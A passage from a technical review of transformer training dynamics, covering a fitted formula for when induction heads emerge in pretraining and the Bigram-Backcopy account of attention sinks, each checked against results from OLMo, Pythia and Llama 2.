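where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the context length. Doubling the batch size shortens the wait by 23%, and doubling the context length shortens it by 35%.

Aoyama and colleagues fitted the three constants by linear regression on logarithms. The formula contains no attention strengths or gradients, so it summarises how full networks behave but isn't a reduced model of their training, and it can't explain why the exponents have these values. The exponents also depend on how emergence is defined. When the researchers defined it by copying accuracy instead of attention, the exponents became 0.59 for batch size and 0.80 for context length.

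### How accurate the formula is

The predicted and observed numbers of training tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the number of tokens is $UBC$ and both sides contain the factor $BC$. A better test is to fit the formula to 28 models and predict the number of steps for the other seven. Across five such splits, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the emergence time. Even this test is lenient, because all six Pythia models used the same batch size and context length, so the fitted set usually included models similar to a held-out Pythia model.

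Aoyama and colleagues repeated six settings with three random seeds. Applying the formula to these settings shows where it is off.

| Batch size | Context length | Steps predicted | Steps measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 |

The measured time falls more slowly as the context gets longer. Going from 64 to 256 tokens cuts it to a third, but going from 1,024 to 2,048 cuts it by only 11%. The effect of batch size also weakens above 128. A power law with fixed exponents can't represent these weakening effects, so the formula is risky to use for contexts longer than those in the experiments.

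The learning-rate schedule may explain part of the steep early decline. Each run raised its learning rate gradually over the first 1% of training. Because every run used a billion tokens, runs with shorter contexts took more steps and had a longer warm-up. With a batch of 16, the warm-up lasted about 9,800 steps at a context of 64, nearly half the time to emergence, but only about 300 steps at a context of 2,048.

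Model size had no detectable effect, with an exponent of −0.003. But the evidence for models above 350 million parameters comes entirely from Pythia. The formula predicts emergence at about step 400 for those models, and the nearest saved checkpoints are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so a moderate effect of size could easily go unnoticed.

### Why longer contexts speed up emergence

The theory of small models predicts that longer contexts delay emergence, but in pretraining they make it happen sooner. Doubling the context length multiplies the emergence time by 4 in the recall task of Muşat and colleagues, by about 2 in the sparse attention model, and by 1.8 for Markov chains. In pretraining, it multiplies the time by about 0.65.

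Aoyama and colleagues attribute the difference to three simultaneous effects. A longer context puts more tokens into each training step, contains more repeated pairs of neighbouring tokens, and makes the right token harder to find among the distractors. They suggest that the first two effects dominate in their runs, while the third is the main effect in associative recall.

Their formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the first effect is due to the number of tokens per step. Halving the batch size while doubling the context length keeps tokens per step constant, but the formula still predicts a 16% shorter wait. This suggests that tokens per step are not the whole explanation. The exponents from the six settings with three seeds give a reduction of only 8%, so the remaining effect is small and uncertain.

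Repeated pairs could explain the opposite sign. In the sparse attention model, the plateau is proportional to the context length divided by the number of copies of the relevant token, so context length has no effect if both grow at the same rate. The small models can't capture the benefit of more tokens per step, because they use the population loss, which doesn't depend on batch size. AdamW also removed most of the effect of length in some of the Markov chain experiments. The opposite sign is therefore weak evidence against the small models' account of the circuit, but it means that their scaling laws can't predict the timing in ordinary pretraining.

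The third effect may appear at the longest contexts. In runs with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, emergence seemed to come later again at the upper end of that range. Aoyama and colleagues call harder retrieval a plausible cause but did not test it separately. Such a test would need to lengthen the context while keeping the tokens per step and the rate of repetition constant.

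### When no induction head forms

Small models also predict that repetition makes the induction head emerge earlier. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages that contained a repeated pair from 30% to 100%, with batch size and context length fixed. More repetition made the final head stronger. The head also tended to emerge earlier, but this trend was not significant. Only seven settings produced a head, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on timing.

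They then generated artificial text from the pair statistics of real text and controlled two quantities. Frequency is how often a token has already occurred in the context, and reliability is how often its earlier successor then follows again. They trained 60 models on different combinations. The boundary between models with and without an induction head was close to

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

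A head needs a reliability of about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and about 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5. The fit used all 60 models, so it describes the boundary but has not been tested on new cases.

A further experiment is hard to reconcile with the reduced models. When each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repetitions, no clear induction head formed even at a frequency and reliability of 0.9. But an induction head does form in the task of Muşat and colleagues, where items and labels are also unrelated outside the context. Other measures showed partial copying in some of the runs with independent tokens, so those runs may have ended during a long plateau.

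### Early emergence and final loss

Earlier emergence does not guarantee a better model. With a context of 1,024 tokens, raising the batch size from 4 to 64 made emergence earlier and lowered the final validation loss. Larger batches made emergence slightly earlier still but raised the final loss. Every run used a billion tokens, so a batch size of 64 allowed about 15,000 steps and a batch size of 512 only 1,900. Emergence time and final loss therefore both depend on batch size, and the experiment gives no reason to think that one causes the other.

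### A small task that produces attention sinks

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) studies attention sinks using equations for a small network, then looks for the same behaviour in a language model. The small network's task, Bigram-Backcopy, uses sequences that begin with a start token and continue with characters whose transition probabilities come from Shakespeare. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "he" is followed by "h".

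In a transformer with one layer and one head, the MLP learned the ordinary transitions and the head did the copying. At characters that are not triggers, the head has nothing useful to add, but softmax makes its attention shares sum to one. The head put most of its attention there on the start token, whose value vector (the information that the head copies from it) became very small, so the head had almost no effect at those characters.

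In the reduced model, the MLP already predicts the transitions perfectly. For a character $v$ that is not a trigger, the network's output scores are

$$z = \log p_v + \frac{e^\alpha\beta + \sum_k M_k\,\xi_k\,\mathbf 1_k}{e^\alpha + M}$$

Here $p_v$ contains the correct probabilities, $\alpha$ is the attention score for the start token and $\beta$ is that token's value vector. Character $k$ has occurred $M_k$ times among $M$ characters, $\xi_k$ is how strongly the head copies it, and $\mathbf 1_k$ is a vector with a single 1 at position $k$. Each character has its own $\alpha$, but every $\alpha$ follows the same growth law.

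Since $\log p_v$ is already correct, anything the head adds is an error unless it raises all scores equally. The model can reduce the error in two ways:

1. If $\beta$ stays fixed with equal entries, a larger $\alpha$ moves attention away from the other characters. The error shrinks like $e^{-\alpha}$ and the extra loss like $e^{-2\alpha}$. Gradient flow then gives $d\alpha/dt \approx c\,e^{-2\alpha}$ for some constant $c$, so $\alpha$ grows as $\tfrac12\log t$. Each tenfold increase in training time adds 1.15 to the score.
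2. If $\alpha$ stays fixed and large, the entries of $\beta$ become nearly equal and keep their initial average. For random starting values and 64 characters, this makes the vector about eight times shorter.

Guo and colleagues use the term "mutual reinforcement" for a loop between the start token's value vector and the attention that token receives. A harmless value vector makes the start token a good place for unneeded attention. Strong attention to the start token then gives its value vector a larger gradient, which makes the vector more harmless.

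The proof covers each half of the cycle with the other half frozen. When both can change, one can partly replace the other. For any $\alpha$, some $\beta$ cancels the error completely, and nothing then drives $\alpha$ to grow. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their equations allow a stable solution without a sink, although their trained networks ended with a large $\alpha$. This mismatch probably arises because the equations assume the same character counts $M_k$ in every sequence. Real counts vary, and a fixed $\beta$ can cancel only their average. The remaining error shrinks like $e^{-\alpha}$, so $\alpha$ keeps growing.

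### Changing the attention function and the optimiser

In the one-layer transformer, the score for the start token rose roughly in proportion to $\log t$ between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then accelerated and levelled off around step 100,000. Guo and colleagues rescaled the curves to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison supports a logarithmic shape but not the coefficient ½.

They also trained the simplified model, with a learnable MLP and an extra matrix that multiplies $\beta$. Its curves resembled the transformer's. Without the extra matrix, the value vector turned into a lasting bias instead of shrinking, so the equations alone did not reproduce this part of the behaviour.

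The theory predicts that a head can switch off without a sink if its attention shares no longer have to sum to one, as softmax requires. With ReLU attention in place of softmax, the transformer learned both parts of the task within 200 steps, and neither the sink nor the small value vector appeared. The best support for the softmax explanation at a realistic scale comes from 2024 work by Gu and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues cite. In that work, sigmoid attention prevented sinks in language models of up to a billion parameters.

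In transformers with three layers, the start token's vector in the residual stream also became extremely long. Its length grew linearly under Adam, but under stochastic gradient descent this growth disappeared and the sinks remained. Guo and colleagues explain the difference with a single number $m$, the vector's length in the direction that attracts attention. Layer normalisation makes the gradient on $m$ shrink quickly as $m$ grows, but Adam's rescaling keeps the steps about equally large. A simulation of $m$ alone gave linear growth with Adam and almost none with stochastic gradient descent. By the same reasoning, Adam should speed up the growth of $\alpha$, whose gradient also shrinks, so there is no firm reason to expect the logarithmic law to hold in ordinary pretraining.

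Later work only partly agrees on the role of the optimiser. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites a study that identifies adaptive optimisers as the main cause of extreme activations. It also reports that switching to Muon, another optimiser, did not prevent them on its own, but a training recipe that combined Muon with other changes did.

### What happened in language-model checkpoints

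Guo and colleagues then examined saved versions of the language model OLMo-7B, from early in training to step 449,000. They looked mainly at the 25th layer and at one short text about summer and winter.

| Prediction | Result in OLMo |
|---|---|
| Attention to the sink grows, then stabilises | Rose quickly to a total of 90–100% on the first token and the full stop, and stayed there |
| The sink's value vector shrinks | Confirmed, mainly between steps 10,000 and 100,000 |
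| Different tokens end up with nearly the same score for the sink | Confirmed with 128 random tokens |
| The sink's residual vector grows linearly | Confirmed |
| The attention score grows logarithmically | Inconclusive |

The last result is inconclusive partly because there were only four checkpoints, including both ends, between steps 10,000 and 100,000, where the growth looked roughly logarithmic.

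The small task also does not explain why the sink is the first token. When Guo and colleagues removed the start token from Bigram-Backcopy, the first character did not become a sink, and attention went to triggers and delimiters instead. OLMo has no start token either, yet whichever token comes first in a text serves as a sink.

A test on Llama 2 7B supports the idea that attention sinks appear in heads that are not contributing to the prediction. One head attended mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text but not on code. Deleting its output clearly worsened predictions for code and barely affected those for Wikipedia text. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports a related experiment that set the first token's value vector to zero in heads that gave that token more than 75% of their attention. The result suggests that the vector carried no useful information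 in those heads.

Other follow-ups examined the feedback during training. In a billion-parameter model, *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) found a sharp peak in the key and value gradients at the first token across checkpoints, which is expected if strong attention exposes that token's value vector to large gradients. *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (2025) derived the feedback from the gradients of a standard attention layer and proposed interrupting it with a gate controlled by the value vectors. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared training with and without a gate on the output of attention. Without the gate, the sink and the enlarged value gradients appeared in the same layers, and the gate weakened both. This is consistent with mutual reinforcement, but a gate also gives a head a direct way to switch off,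 so both may have weakened for that reason instead.

The linear growth of the residual vector may not be general. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, tracked the largest activation in each layer, relative to the median, in nine Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. In the middle layers, this ratio rose logarithmically. In the first and last few layers, it peaked early and then declined. They fitted both patterns with

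$$f(t) = A e^{-\lambda x}\log x + K, \qquad x = \gamma t + t_0$$

which explained 98.4% of the variation on average. This formula has five constants, and each of the 188 layers needs its own set. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues chose it by looking at the curves and leave its theoretical basis open. They could predict the constants from a model's architecture, though less accurately for the timing than for the final level. Their ratio differs from the vector length that Guo and colleagues measured, so the two results need not conflict, but linear growth in one layer of OLMo is not enough to establish a rule for language models.

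### Which of the five tests have been run

The evidence from pretraining covers the five tests unevenly.

| Test | Induction heads | Attention sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Curve match | Not possible, since the formula gives only a time | Partly passed in OLMo, with the growth law unresolved |
| Restriction test | Not run | Not run |
| Scaling test | Passed by the fitted formula within its range, while small-model laws predict the wrong direction | Not run |
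| Intervention test | Inconclusive for the effect of repetition on timing | Passed for softmax, mixed for the optimiser |
| Outcome test | A fitted boundary, without held-out cases | Not run for which heads become sinks |

The fine-tuning of Llama 2 on two-hop prompts doesn't fill any of these gaps, because it has no recorded learning curve. Nobody appears to have run a restriction test in pretraining. The test would be hard to run on induction heads, since a language model has many of them and their directions are unknown in advance. It would be easier to run on attention sinks. A researcher could take an early checkpoint, let only the first token's key and value vectors change, and see whether the sink still develops at the same rate.
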